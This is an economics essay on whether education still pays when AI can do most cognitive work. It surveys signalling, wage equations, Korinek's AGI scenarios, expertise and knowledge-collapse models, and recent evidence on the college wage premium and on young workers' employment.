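# Education and Skills When AI Can Do Most Cognitive Work

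## Why education pays, and why capable AI puts that in doubt

Economists usually treat schooling as an investment because students, families and governments give up time and money now so that the student can earn more later. Advanced AI puts those later earnings in doubt, because schools and universities mostly teach cognitive skills and machines now do a growing share of cognitive work. This affects both young people deciding how long to study and adults whose training may lose its value. In the United States, the investment still pays on average. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Education pays, 2025* (2026) shows that more education goes with higher earnings and lower unemployment. How long this lasts depends on why the investment pays.

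### Human capital and signalling

Economists have two main explanations for why education pays, and most accept some of each. Human capital theory, associated with Gary Becker, holds that school gives people knowledge and skills that make them more productive, and employers pay for the extra output. An accountancy student learns to prepare accounts, and a firm that needs accounts pays more for someone who can prepare them.

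In Michael Spence's signalling theory, part of a degree's value comes from showing employers ability that the graduate already had. Employers cannot see ability directly when they hire, so they look for something that able people find easier to get. Suppose a degree adds $300,000 to lifetime pay. If the fees and effort of finishing the course cost an able student the equivalent of $200,000 and a less able student $400,000, only the able student enrols. Employers can then rely on the degree as a sign of ability even if the course taught nothing.

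AI threatens the value of skills and signals differently. A skill loses value when a cheaper source of it appears. If software can prepare the accounts, for example, the firm pays less for a person who has learnt how. A signal can fail even if skills keep all their value. In the example, an AI system that writes coursework might cut the less able student's cost from $400,000 to $250,000, which is below the gain, so both students enrol and the degree no longer separates them. A signal can also stay accurate but become worthless because employers no longer need the ability it indicates. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, the economist Korinek (2024) expects the signalling value of degrees to decline under very advanced AI, though they may keep some social status.

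The damage also depends on why degrees pay. If degrees were pure signals, losing them would leave employers knowing less about applicants, but the country would lose no skills. A fall in the value of degrees that are mostly human capital means that machines have made skills that take years to learn less scarce.

### The wage equation and log points

Labour economists summarise the link between schooling and pay in an equation that bears Jacob Mincer's name:

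ln(wage) = a + r × schooling + b × experience + c × experience²

Here ln is the natural logarithm, the wage is hourly pay, and schooling and experience are in years. Surveys rarely record how long people have worked, so researchers tend to use potential experience, which is roughly the time since a person left school. The terms b and c describe how pay changes with experience. Normally c is negative, so each further year adds less. For example, with b at 0.04 and c at −0.0005, pay grows by about 4% a year at the start of a career and about 2% a year after two decades.

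The most important term here is r, the return to schooling, which is the proportional rise in hourly pay associated with one more year of education. An estimate of r combines the effects of human capital, signalling, and any family advantages that lead some people both to study longer and to earn more, so nobody can tell from r alone how much of the rise school produced.

Researchers usually report r in log points, which are hundredths of a natural logarithm. Raising e to the power x/100 and subtracting one converts x log points to a percentage. The conversion changes large values much more than small ones. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) estimates that before the release of ChatGPT, a year of schooling returned 7.5 log points, or 7.8%, in the US occupations most exposed to AI. *Extending the Race between Education and Technology* (Autor, Goldin and Katz,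 2020) puts the pay gap between American college and high-school graduates in 2017 at 67.4 log points, which means the college graduates earned 96% more.

That gap is closely related to the college wage premium, the gap in hourly pay between workers with at least a bachelor's degree and workers without one. Autor and colleagues compare college graduates only with people who stopped at high school, and for recent decades they use the weekly pay of full-time workers. Levels from different series are therefore not exactly comparable. This includes the more recent series in Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026), in which the premium drops from 0.626 in 2022 to 0.575 in 2026.

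Autor and colleagues estimate that a year of college returned 7.6 log points in 1980, 12.6 in 2000 and 14.1 in 2017, while the return to a year of school before college hardly changed. Log points can be added, so four years of college at the 2017 rate come to 56.4 log points, or 76% more pay.

The equation also gives a way to write down the threat to human capital. Levy Yeyati and colleagues split what a worker knows into codified knowledge, which people can write down and teach and machines can supply, and practice-based knowledge, the judgement that comes from doing the work. Schooling stands in for the codified part. In their model the employer pools the worker's codified knowledge E with the machine's M, and the return to schooling becomes

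r = λ × θ × E / (E + M)

where λ is the rate at which a year of school adds to codified knowledge and θ is the weight of codified knowledge in output. If M grows from nothing until it equals E, the last fraction falls from one to a half. With θ fixed, a return of 7.5 log points drops to 3.75. Educated workers need not become less productive or even worse paid in this model; an extra year of school just makes less difference to what they earn.

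Adding E and M treats the machine as a substitute for schooled knowledge, with a unit from either source worth the same. The result depends heavily on this assumption, which the algebra can't test. If people need schooling to direct an AI system or catch its mistakes, then AI is partly a complement to schooling. It would raise the value of what people learnt, and r could stay level or rise.

### The race between education and technology

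The wage equation describes pay at one moment. To explain why the gap between graduates and others widens or narrows over decades, economists use an image from Jan Tinbergen, who in 1974 described a race between education and technology. Schools and colleges increase the supply of skilled workers, new technology increases employers' demand for them, and the pay gap widens when demand gets ahead. Lawrence Katz and Kevin Murphy applied the idea to American wages in 1992, with an equation that economists still use:

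log premium = (1/σ) × [D − ln(graduates ÷ non-graduates)]

D is relative demand. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily employers swap one kind of worker for the other. When σ is high, a glut of graduates barely lowers graduate pay.

The equation follows from two assumptions: that graduates S and non-graduates U produce output together as imperfect substitutes, and that each group earns what one more worker of its kind would add. In symbols, output is

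Q = [α(A × S)^ρ + (1 − α)(B × U)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Dividing the marginal product of S by that of U and taking logs gives the race equation, where D = σ ln(α/(1 − α)) + (σ − 1) ln(A/B). Technology can therefore raise demand for graduates by increasing their share of the work (a higher α) or, when σ is above one, by making them more productive relative to everyone else (a higher A/B).

Autor and colleagues estimate σ at about 1.62 from American data for 1914 to 2017. Suppose the number of graduates per non-graduate rises by 10% while demand stays the same. The log of 1.10 is 0.095, and dividing that by 1.62 gives 0.059. A log premium of 0.674 would therefore fall to 0.615, and the graduates' wage advantage would shrink from 96% to 85%. The premium would stay at 0.674 only if D also rose by 9.5 log points.

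The same arithmetic gives a history of the century, here in log points a year from Autor and colleagues:

| Period | Growth in relative demand | Growth in relative supply | Change in premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1914–1939 | 1.66 | 2.57 | −0.56 |
| 1939–1959 | 1.80 | 2.63 | −0.51 |
| 1959–1979 | 3.63 | 3.51 | 0.07 |
| 1979–1999 | 4.21 | 2.28 | 1.19 |
| 1999–2017 | 2.28 | 1.96 | 0.20 |

Autor and colleagues can't observe demand directly, so they infer it from supply and the premium, which means the rows fit the equation by construction. Better evidence is that supply and a few smooth demand trends together track the premium closely over the whole period, with exceptions such as the 1940s, when strong unions and government pressure on wages probably reduced the premium further. Firms and industries also kept shifting towards educated workers even as those workers became more expensive, as we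 would expect if demand were rising.

This history made a strong case for more higher education. Americans born in 1951 averaged 5.9 more years of schooling than those born in 1876, but those born in 1987 averaged only 1.1 more than the 1951 cohort. Autor and colleagues attribute 62% of the premium's faster growth after 1979 to the slowdown in the supply of graduates. If a shortage of graduates caused much of the inequality, producing more would reduce it and also raise output. Katz (2025), in *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, cites an estimate that rising educational attainment alone accounts for 45% of worldwide growth in income per head since 1980. Korinek credits Katz and Murphy's work with justifying greater investment in education and shaping how people around the world thought about it.

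The account had begun to fit the data less well before generative AI could have been the cause. Katz finds that the model predicts a higher premium in the 2020s than Americans earned, and that the actual premium has been flat since 2015. The value of σ is also in dispute. The Minneapolis Fed's *What happened to the college wage premium* reports evidence that the two groups have become easier to substitute for each other over time, and the Cleveland Fed (2025) argues for a higher σ than the older literature used. At a σ of 4, the same 10% rise in supply would cut the premium by only 2.4 log points.

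### Korinek's question

This reasoning assumes that technology keeps raising D, as it did for most of the twentieth century. Earlier computers needed explicit instructions, as Katz notes, so they took over routine clerical and production tasks and left graduates the work that no one could write instructions for. Machine learning systems infer what to do from examples, and can take on non-routine work such as writing or analysing data.

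Korinek wrote his paper for a conference of the Peterson Institute for International Economics and the International Monetary Fund, and published it in September 2024. It sets out eight challenges for economic policy, and education and skill development come second. Many marketable skills may become obsolete, he writes, "challenging the role of education as a means to acquire marketable skills". Put as a question: what is left of the case for investing in education if machines can supply the skills that schools teach? (His own answer is that its economic value will shrink to a few kinds of work while its civic value persists.)

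He asks it about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do any cognitive task at or above human level. He assumes for the sake of argument that AGI will arrive and that robots able to do any physical work will follow soon after. Output then depends on capital and on L + M, where L is human labour and M is machines that substitute perfectly for it. He also holds that his account of the challenges is broadly right even if full AGI does not come soon.

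Machines can be added to the race equation in the same way, as extra graduates, which shows how much the old policy advice depends on machines not doing graduates' work. Suppose AI does as much graduate-level work as all the graduates do, and nothing else, so that relative supply doubles. The log premium then falls by 0.693 (the log of 2) divided by 1.62 (the estimate of σ), or 0.428. That takes it from 0.674 to 0.246 and cuts the graduates' pay advantage from 96% to 28%. A government that then expanded its universities would be adding to a supply that AI had already doubled. These figures are only illustrative, because the estimate of σ comes from a century in which supply was entirely human and grew by two or three per cent a year. They also describe only the ratio of graduate pay to other pay, which could fall because graduates earn less or because everyone else earns more. In Korinek's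 full scenario, which includes robots, wages in general eventually lose value.

AI in late 2026 has moved part of the way towards this, and unevenly. The evaluation group METR rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long human testers take to do them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and getting harder to measure. On METR's original tasks, the length doubled every four months, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Judgement lags behind, however. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

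### What exposure scores measure

AGI does not yet exist, so economists study current AI, and most begin by sorting occupations by AI exposure, which is how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. Many researchers use a set of exposure scores that Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans published in 2021, which rates occupations by the human abilities they require. Levy Yeyati and colleagues use these scores to compare workers in the most exposed quarter of occupations with workers in the least exposed quarter, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The scores' age is an advantage in this comparison, because wage changes after the release could not have influenced them.

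The University of Hawaii's economic research group, UHERO, stresses that exposure describes where AI capabilities overlap with job tasks and does not forecast unemployment. A job can have a high exposure score whether AI replaces the worker or makes the worker faster, and those two cases can have opposite effects on pay.

Not all the scores measure the same thing. *The Privilege of Exposure* (2026), a study of salaried graduates in India, compares several. Monthly earnings are 22% (20 log points) higher for each standard deviation increase in an ability-based score like that of Felten and colleagues. With the International Labour Organization's automation score, earnings rise over most of the scale but fall at the top, where the most automatable clerical jobs sit. Neither pattern shows how AI affected pay, since well-paid work required a lot of cognitive ability long before chatbots existed.

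Comparisons of this kind also need occupations that are mostly unaffected by AI, to show what would have happened to pay without it. Some such occupations still exist, but AGI in Korinek's sense would affect every occupation that depends on cognitive work. An estimate of the gap between more and less exposed jobs in 2026 could therefore badly understate what happens to schooling when hardly any low-exposure jobs remain.

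## Three views of what schooling should become

What schools should teach depends on what employers will still pay people to do once machines handle most cognitive work. Korinek expects very little such work to remain eventually, so he wants schools to prepare children mainly for citizenship and for the few jobs where customers want a human. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) expect AI to raise the value of human expertise in some occupations and lower it in others, which makes judgement worth teaching through practice. Other economists think students and schools may have too little incentive to produce the right kind of knowledge, even if human knowledge stays valuable.

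### If machines can replace labour

Korinek's argument starts from what is scarce. For the economy before industrialisation he writes output as Y = A F(T, L), where A is technology, T is land and L is labour. Land was fixed and the population was not, so extra people pushed wages down to subsistence. In the industrial economy, Y = A F(K, L), and capital K takes the place of land. Firms could build more factories but could not build more workers. Labour became the bottleneck, and wages rose about 20-fold along with output. With AGI and capable robots, the equation becomes

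Y = A F(K, L + M)

where M is machines that do the same work as people. A firm that needs another worker can now buy one.

In a common textbook form of F, Y = A × K^0.3 × (L + M)^0.7, so a worker earns 0.7 × A × (K / (L + M))^0.3. If machines bring L + M to ten times the human workforce while A and K stay the same, output rises fivefold, the wage halves, and workers' share of income drops from 70% to 7%. The wage falls only because M outgrows K. If K also rose tenfold, the wage would return to its original level. Korinek's conclusion therefore depends on machines becoming cheap as well as capable. No firm will pay a worker more than it costs to run a machine that does the same job, so cheaper machines lower the most a worker can earn.

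The equation has no term for schooling, but we can add one by supposing that a graduate supplies 1.5 units of labour and everyone else supplies one. If pay per unit halves, the graduate still earns 50% more than other workers, but the extra pay is half what it was and tuition costs the same. Korinek goes further and expects AGI to make the skills themselves largely obsolete.

How soon this happens, and whether it happens at all, depends on how quickly AI improves and how complex human work is. With Donghyun Suh, Korinek modelled work as tasks of varying complexity, which AI automates up to a limit that rises over time. They describe four scenarios:

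| Scenario | Tasks left for people | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Always some | Rise indefinitely, with output growing about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | None within 20 years | Rise at first, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | None within 5 years | Begin to collapse in year 3 |
| Bout of automation | Many go at once, but some always remain | Collapse, then recover as capital accumulates |

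The bout-of-automation scenario comes closest to a world in which AI does most cognitive work but not all work. In that scenario, wages recover because firms keep adding capital until labour is scarce again. This might not help schooling, because if the remaining tasks were mostly physical or personal, wages could recover while academic skills still earned little.

Korinek lists eight reasons why some human jobs would remain after AGI arrives. He expects four to fade: the time it takes to build and deploy the machines, the implicit knowledge that machines must first learn through practice, customers' distrust, and laws that require a human. In the meantime, many doctors and lawyers may become a "human veneer" for AI-generated advice. The other four depend on people wanting a human to do the work. They are authentic connection in work such as therapy and childcare, the identity of the performer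 in sport and the arts, religious roles, and human judgement about whether AI systems act on human values. He thinks these will last longer, though demand for some may shrink too.

His advice to schools follows from this list. Before AGI, students need AI literacy, which means knowing what AI systems can and cannot do, interpreting their output, and recognising when a decision needs human judgement. After AGI, education for work would mostly prepare people for jobs where customers want a human. Civic education matters both before and after AGI, and is the only part of his advice that holds whatever happens to wages, because citizens have to understand how AI is changing their society before they can argue about how to govern it.

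In *Anton Korinek*, an interview by Sablik (2025) for the Richmond Fed's magazine, Korinek said education should now make everyone fluent in AI, from primary school to doctoral study. He was about to help teach an AI course at his own children's school. He and his wife want their children to grow up "as happy humans and good citizens first". He warned that schools today may be training the equivalent of spinners and weavers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. He was relaxed about people losing skills they no longer need, comparing them to economists, who don't have farmers' muscles but can go to the gym if they want exercise.

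Korinek expects universities to suffer more than schools, because basic education serves wider social purposes, while people seek degrees largely for the promise of higher pay. AI tutors would compete with universities at lower cost, and human teachers would at best guide students through lessons that AI delivers. Tenure commits universities to specialists whose subjects may lose relevance, and it lets those specialists decide what to teach. Universities would have to spend heavily on computing power and robotics to stay relevant in research as AI replaced researchers.

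Some economists object that comparative advantage will always leave people something worth doing. Suppose an AI system can write 100 reports or give 20 lessons in an hour, and a person can write one report or give one lesson. Each lesson the AI gives means five fewer reports, while each lesson the person gives means only one fewer. Both sides gain if the person teaches and trades each lesson for between one and five reports. Korinek accepts this but replies that the terms of trade can still worsen for people. If the AI improves to 50 lessons an hour, each lesson it gives means only two fewer reports. The person still has a comparative advantage in teaching, but can now trade an hour of it for at most two reports instead of five. He points out that horses still have a comparative advantage over humans in some things, yet the combustion engine greatly reduced their economic value.

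This reply shows only that pay can fall. Whether it does depends largely on which tasks AI gets better at. If the machine had improved only at writing reports, to 200 an hour, a lesson could earn up to ten.

### If AI takes only some of the tasks

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, study that question one occupation at a time. Forty years ago, computers seemed equally likely to ruin two American jobs, accounting clerk and inventory clerk, because both involved a lot of routine record-keeping. Autor and Thompson report that between 1980 and 2018, average real hourly pay for accounting clerks rose from $13.07 to $18.17, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. For inventory clerks, pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43 and the number rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million.

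They explain the difference by the tasks that computers left to each group of clerks. Accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic, so accounting clerks spent more of their time on difficult reconciliations and problem-solving, which fewer people could do. Scanners and inventory systems took over tracking and price calculations, which had been the hard part of an inventory clerk's job. The remaining work was mainly counting and stocking, which many more people were qualified to do. The framework assumes that workers can do any task at or below their own level of expertise and none above it, and that everyone in an occupation must do all the tasks that machines have not taken over.

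Autor and Thompson tested this on 303 occupations. They scored each task's expertise by how rare and specialised the words in its official description were, then compared descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks had disappeared and which were new. When an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, wages rose by 18% and employment tended to fall. The scores also measure something other than schooling, because among occupations with similar education levels, those that require one standard deviation more expertise pay 16% to 31% more.

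They acknowledge that employment may instead have fallen because accounting clerks became so productive that employers needed fewer of them. The difference matters for schools because training more people helps when qualified workers are scarce but does little when employers want fewer.

Applied to AI, the framework predicts that the same tool can help some workers in a profession and hurt others. For a senior software engineer, writing standard code is the easy part of the job, and handing it to AI leaves more time for design. For a junior engineer, writing that code is the expert part, so entry-level pay is likely to fall. Junior engineers have also traditionally become senior ones by doing this work. *The AI Expertise Paradox*, a discussion in Issues in Science and Technology, raises the same concern, that automating routine knowledge work may take away the "productive struggle" through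 which people develop deep judgement.

Autor and Thompson think other institutions can replace the lost experience. Medical residencies, apprenticeships, legal clerkships and flight simulators already let novices practise under supervision before anyone relies on them. They advise extending this kind of learning, with public money if necessary, and using AI to build simulations for many more occupations. Such training would be most valuable for expertise that AI can teach but can't apply.

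It isn't clear how much expertise of that kind there will be. Korinek argues that machines, like people, will need practice to acquire implicit knowledge, but will acquire it faster. Even in a niche trade such as restoring antique clocks, he thinks it will probably be quicker to pass the knowledge to a machine than to another person, and easier to spread it afterwards. Autor and Thompson concede much of this, since they think AI has "arguably overcome" the old need for explicit instructions. They also note that teams of humans and machines beat the best chess and Go programs only briefly, after which human help no longer improved the programs' play.

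They reply that people keep finding new kinds of expertise. About 60% of American employment in 2018 was in specialities that did not exist in 1940, and Autor and Thompson call the belief that only so much expertise remains to master a "lump of expertise fallacy". This record is encouraging, but almost all of it comes from a period when machines could not learn by example, so we can't tell from it whether people will master the next speciality before AI does. Autor and Thompson are highly confident that most adults will still have broadly familiar jobs in 2030, but they are less sure about 2040 and 2050, and a child who started school in 2026 will not leave until about 2039.

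### If people and schools choose the wrong learning

Autor and Thompson expect new training arrangements to appear if expertise is valuable enough. That works best when whoever invests in learning also gets the benefit. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model a world in which much of the benefit goes to other people.

A good decision in their model needs two kinds of knowledge. A doctor, for example, needs general knowledge of how diseases work and specific knowledge of the patient. The specific knowledge is useless without the general. A learner's effort produces both, but the learner is rewarded only for the specific knowledge. The general knowledge goes into a common stock that everyone draws on, and no one contributes enough to it to affect their own results. AI then offers advice about the specific case.

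The precision of a person's specific knowledge is

Y = p + λe + a

where p is what the person knew already, e is effort, λ is how much a unit of effort teaches, and a is the accuracy of the AI advice. The chance of a correct judgement rises with Y, but by less and less, so better advice reduces what further effort adds. People sensibly make less effort. The stock of general knowledge, X, changes from one generation to the next according to

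1/X(next) = 1/(X + E) + d

where E is the general knowledge that everyone's effort adds and d is how fast the world makes old knowledge out of date. With X at 4, E at 1 and d at 0.05, the next generation also inherits 4. If AI advice halves E, the next generation inherits 3.67. Specific knowledge is worth less when general knowledge is poorer, so that generation has even less reason to make an effort.

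Where the decline stops depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. Acemoglu and colleagues find that the outcome changes at an elasticity of 4, at which a 10% cut in the reward for extra effort reduces effort by about a third. If the elasticity is lower, general knowledge settles at a reduced but positive level. If it is higher, general knowledge that falls too far keeps falling towards zero, and once AI advice passes a certain accuracy, this happens from any starting point. They do not estimate the elasticity, so the collapse is a theoretical possibility, not a forecast. In both cases, under one further technical condition, more accurate advice can improve welfare up to a point, beyond which it makes people worse off in the long run.

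Their most striking policy is to make AI advice worse on purpose, which they call garbling. If general knowledge has declined, a regulator would first block the advice completely so that people rebuild that knowledge, then allow advice again, but only up to the accuracy that benefits people most. This would be very hard to do, since the regulator would have to measure a society's general knowledge and keep people away from unrestricted models. Better ways of pooling what people learn would raise welfare without restricting AI advice.

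Doctors must train for a minimum number of years, which sets a lower limit on their effort and makes it less sensitive to incentives. By the same reasoning, a government could justify compulsory learning by what it adds to the shared stock of knowledge, even if it did not raise students' own pay.

Robbins (2026), in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that this model assumes identical generations of people who each make one choice and disappear. Real societies have older experts who teach and maintain standards for reasons that AI advice does not weaken. If even a few of them keep adding to the stock of general knowledge, it cannot settle at zero. Robbins points out that Acemoglu and colleagues get the same result when they let AI generate some general knowledge of its own. Rather than garble AI advice, Robbins would create posts for senior practitioners to audit and correct what AI systems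 produce.

The objection rules out only the worst outcome. When Acemoglu and colleagues add AI-generated knowledge to their model, the stock of knowledge still settles at a lower level as the advice becomes more accurate. Experts start as novices, so if young people stop making the effort now, there will be fewer experts to do the auditing in thirty years.

Schools could require that effort, but they also face poor incentives. *Training for Obsolescence?* (Peterson, 2025) models a school that divides students' time between skill A, such as routine coding, and skill B, such as negotiation. AI makes A easier to teach but also lowers its wage. A "naive" planner sees the better teaching results but values both skills at their old wages, while an "informed" planner foresees the new wages. Peterson proves that the gap between how the two planners divide students' time widens as AI spreads.

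For example, suppose learning grows with the square root of the time spent, and both planners begin with an even split. AI then makes teaching A 50% more productive and halves A's wage. The naive planner raises A's share of the timetable to 69%, and the informed planner cuts it to 36%. If the wage fell by only a fifth, the informed planner would also raise A's share, to 59%. Peterson assumes the effect on wages outweighs the effect on teaching, and the case for moving away from A depends on that assumption.

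There is only weak evidence that AI is best at teaching the skills it can most easily replace. Peterson asked 20 educators how much AI would improve the teaching of various skills, and used a language model to rank the same skills by how easily AI could replace them at work. Across 90 skills, the rank correlation was a moderate 0.377. The sample was small and self-selected, and both measures record expectations, so Peterson treats the result only as motivation for the paper's model. The naive planner is also an extreme case, because real schools and students notice when wages change. But they notice late, and a course takes years to finish, so some of the gap would remain as long as AI kept improving.

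Two extensions add to the problem. Schools judged on test scores adopt too much AI, because they face no penalty when easier work keeps students from developing persistence. There may also be a "substitution trap", in which basic and advanced levels of a skill keep their value but AI replaces people at the intermediate level. Peterson advises teaching everyone the basics and helping some students reach real expertise. Peterson also recommends that governments publish scenarios for future wages and that accreditors check whether colleges develop skills such as resilience.

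### Where the views part

Korinek disagrees with the others about whether lasting complements to AI exist. In the long run, he expects them mainly where people want a human for the human's own sake. Autor and Thompson hope for a continuing supply of new expertise but admit that it might stop. The two incentive models assume that lasting complements exist. Peterson's skill B never loses value, and in the main model of Acemoglu and colleagues, only human effort produces general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues do accept that AI can already create real knowledge where a machine can check the answer, as in formal proofs. If machines become able to check answers in more fields, it will matter less if people learn less.

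Even if some human skills complement AI, schools may not be the place to teach them. The training that Autor and Thompson admire takes place largely in hospitals, workshops and simulators, so their argument could justify moving money from classrooms to supervised work. Some of Korinek's remaining jobs, such as childcare, depend more on being a person than on years of study. In Peterson's model, schools can teach the durable skill, but their incentives lead them to spend less and less time on it.

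The dispute over private incentives affects how to read the wage evidence. A falling return to schooling is a good reason to study less, or to study something else, if learners receive most of the benefit of their learning. But if Acemoglu and colleagues are right, wages don't reflect what each person's learning adds to the shared stock of knowledge, so a society that cut schooling in line with wages would cut too much.

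## Whether employers already pay less for schooling, and whether AI is the cause

American employers pay less extra for a degree than they did in 2022. In a paper on the college wage premium, José Azar, Mireia Giné and Javier Sanz-Espín found that graduates earned 87% more per hour than other workers in 2022 and 78% more in 2026 (a fall from 0.626 to 0.575 log points). It is much harder to show that AI caused the fall.

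### How much of the fall AI could explain

The College Investor's *The College Wage Premium Just Fell To Its Mid-1990s Level* (2026) reports that graduates' real hourly wages fell by about 2% while other workers' rose by about 3.3%. More than half of the narrowing of the pay gap therefore came from other workers' gains. Cheap AI could produce both changes, but so could anything else that raised demand for less educated workers.

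Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín apply the race equation to the premium. With σ at 1.62 and steady demand, the number of graduates per non-graduate would have had to grow by about 8 log points in four years to produce the fall of 0.051. They find that supply alone can't account for the fall, and infer that relative demand for graduates dropped, the first sustained drop in a series that starts in 1914. The inferred drop includes every influence on relative pay that the supply figures don't capture.

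They then estimate AI's share. They use an exposure index by Tyna Eloundou and coauthors, which scores how much of a job's work a language model could speed up. Going from zero to full exposure went with a wage change of −0.086 (in logs) by 2026. The College Investor reports that the average graduate's occupation scored 0.473 in 2022 and the average non-graduate's scored 0.302. The calculation is

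(0.473 − 0.302) × 0.086 = 0.0147

0.0147 ÷ 0.051 = 0.29

The paper's own figure is roughly 28%, and the difference is probably rounding. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín call these patterns "noncausal". The wage effect includes anything that slowed pay in exposed jobs after 2022, including the technology layoffs of that winter. Even if AI caused the entire wage effect, about 70% of the fall would need another explanation.

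The calculation may also miss a narrowing of the pay gap between more and less educated workers in the same occupation, because it assigns them all the same loss.

### Schooling and experience inside exposed occupations

Levy Yeyati and colleagues look for that narrowing. Their model, in which machines supply the codified knowledge that schools teach, also has a prediction about experience. In simplified form, the return to one more year of work is

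(1 − θ) × g − Ω × q

where 1 − θ is the weight of practice-based knowledge in output and g is the proportion by which another year adds to that knowledge. The second term covers know-how that works only with the old tools: q is how much of it a year adds, and Ω is the share of its value that AI destroys. If codified and practice-based knowledge are complements, θ falls as machines supply more of the codified kind, and practice counts for more.

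Suppose θ falls from 0.50 to 0.47, a year of work adds 10% to a novice's practical knowledge and 1% to a veteran's, and obsolescence lowers each worker's return to a year of experience by 0.1 log points. The novice's return then rises by 0.2 log points overall (0.3 minus 0.1), and the veteran's falls by 0.07 (0.03 minus 0.1).

The data are 315,930 wage reports from the Current Population Survey, a monthly US government household survey, for January 2018 to June 2026. The quarter of occupations most exposed to AI includes software developers, accountants, lawyers and secretaries, and the least exposed quarter includes truck drivers, waiters and construction labourers. After ChatGPT's release, the return to a year of schooling fell from 7.5 to 6.9 log points in the most exposed quarter and stayed at 1.7 in the least exposed. The two changes differ by 0.55 log points, with a standard error of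 0.19. The return to a year of experience rose by 0.26 log points for people three years into their careers, barely changed at fifteen years, and fell by 0.12 at twenty-five.

For a four-year degree, the earlier return was 30 log points, or 35% more pay. A drop of 0.55 log points per year of schooling reduces that to 27.8 log points, or 32%. Someone who would have earned $30 an hour without the degree now gains about 90 cents an hour less from having it. These figures compare colleagues in the same occupation, so they exclude the value of a degree in getting into a better-paid occupation. Without controls for occupation and personal characteristics, the earlier return was about 11.5 log points per year of schooling.

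Levy Yeyati and colleagues reran the comparison in many ways:

| Version | Change in the return to schooling (log points) |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | −0.55 |
| Same cap on recorded pay in every month | −0.53 |
| Top earners' pay entered at the Census average | −0.09 |
| Computer and mathematical occupations left out | −0.49 |
| Eloundou index instead of the Felten index | −0.42 |
| Exposure to image generation only | −0.70 |
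| Exposure to language models only | −0.14 |
| Second-lowest quarter of exposure against the lowest | −0.49 |
| False release date of January 2020 | −0.02 |

The figure of −0.09 probably doesn't overturn the main estimate. The survey doesn't report the exact pay of top earners, who make up 11.5% of the exposed group and 0.7% of the comparison group. Until March 2023 it recorded their pay as a fixed cap of $2,884.61 a week, and from April it recorded the average pay of the top 3%. The main estimate treats each of these workers as earning at least a certain amount, while the harsh test treats the Census average as their actual pay. In any month, a top earner with a doctorate and one with a bachelor's degree then appear to earn the same, which erases much of the difference that the test should measure. Applying the old cap to the whole period is a fairer way to check whether the rule change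 explains the effect, and the effect remains. Both that check and the main estimate still assume that log wages follow a normal distribution above the cap.

The comparisons between exposure groups cast more doubt on AI as the cause. Exposure to language models alone, the technology that ChatGPT brought to the public, gives an effect too small to distinguish from zero. Comparing two groups of low-exposure occupations with each other produces nearly the same fall as the main comparison. Levy Yeyati and colleagues point out that the gap between those two groups was already narrowing before ChatGPT, while their main comparison shows no earlier trend. Even so, the effect does not grow steadily with exposure. When they split occupations into fifths by exposure and compared each with the least exposed, the falls were 0.47, 0.48, 0.30 and 0.61. The drop was also largest in the first year, at 0.91,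 when AI tools were still spreading through workplaces.

They also cite a 2026 working paper by Absawy that uses the same survey and finds a rising education premium. They suspect that the change in how the survey records top earners inflated Absawy's result. Pay differences by schooling did shrink in exposed occupations after 2022, and AI is a plausible cause, but this design doesn't separate its effect well from a wider compression of pay.

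### Causes older than ChatGPT

The college wage premium stopped growing long before AI chatbots could have affected it. Katz calculates that rising returns to education explain 75% of the growth in American wage inequality from 1980 to 2000, but only 33% from 2000 to 2023. Bengali, Valletta and Zhao (2025), in *Explaining Stagnation in the College Wage Premium*, attribute the stagnation mainly to demand, because technology was no longer shifting work towards graduates as quickly. They reach this conclusion after allowing for the growing share of women among graduates and for changes in how employers combine workers.

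*New Technologies and the College Premium* (Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo, 2025) suggests why that shift might slow while technology kept improving. In its account, graduates' advantage is that they learn new technologies faster than other people, and this advantage fades as a technology becomes standard and easier to use. Suppose firms adopt ten new technologies a year and each requires graduates for its first ten years. At any time, a hundred technologies require graduates. If adoption drops to five a year, that number gradually falls to fifty, even though firms keep adopting new technologies.

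The three economists tested this against text data on technologies and the skills employers wanted as each one aged. In the 2026 version, *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change*, they report that new technologies start out skill-intensive and become less so. The pace at which new technologies were created rose from the 1970s and tapered off in the 2000s. Given that history, their model produces a 32% rise in the college premium that begins to reverse in the 2010s. It also explains why the premium is higher in dense cities and rose first for the young. The recent fall in the premium could therefore be a delayed effect of the slowdown in new technologies that began twenty years ago.

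Another possible explanation is a change in who graduates. Bharat Chandar found that falling average skill among graduates explains a sizeable share of the slowdown in the growth of the college wage premium. In that case, employers may value a given level of skill as much as ever, but the average graduate has less of it.

### Fewer jobs for young workers

Wage comparisons include only people who have jobs, so the measured return to schooling can hold steady even if employers respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) examines this using payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Employment of this age group in the more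 exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81).

Older workers show no comparable gap. Firms hired fewer young people but did not lay off more of them, and base pay barely changed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Young people's employment fell by about 10% for each standard deviation increase in use that hands the task to the AI. Their employment showed no such pattern with use that helps a person do the task.

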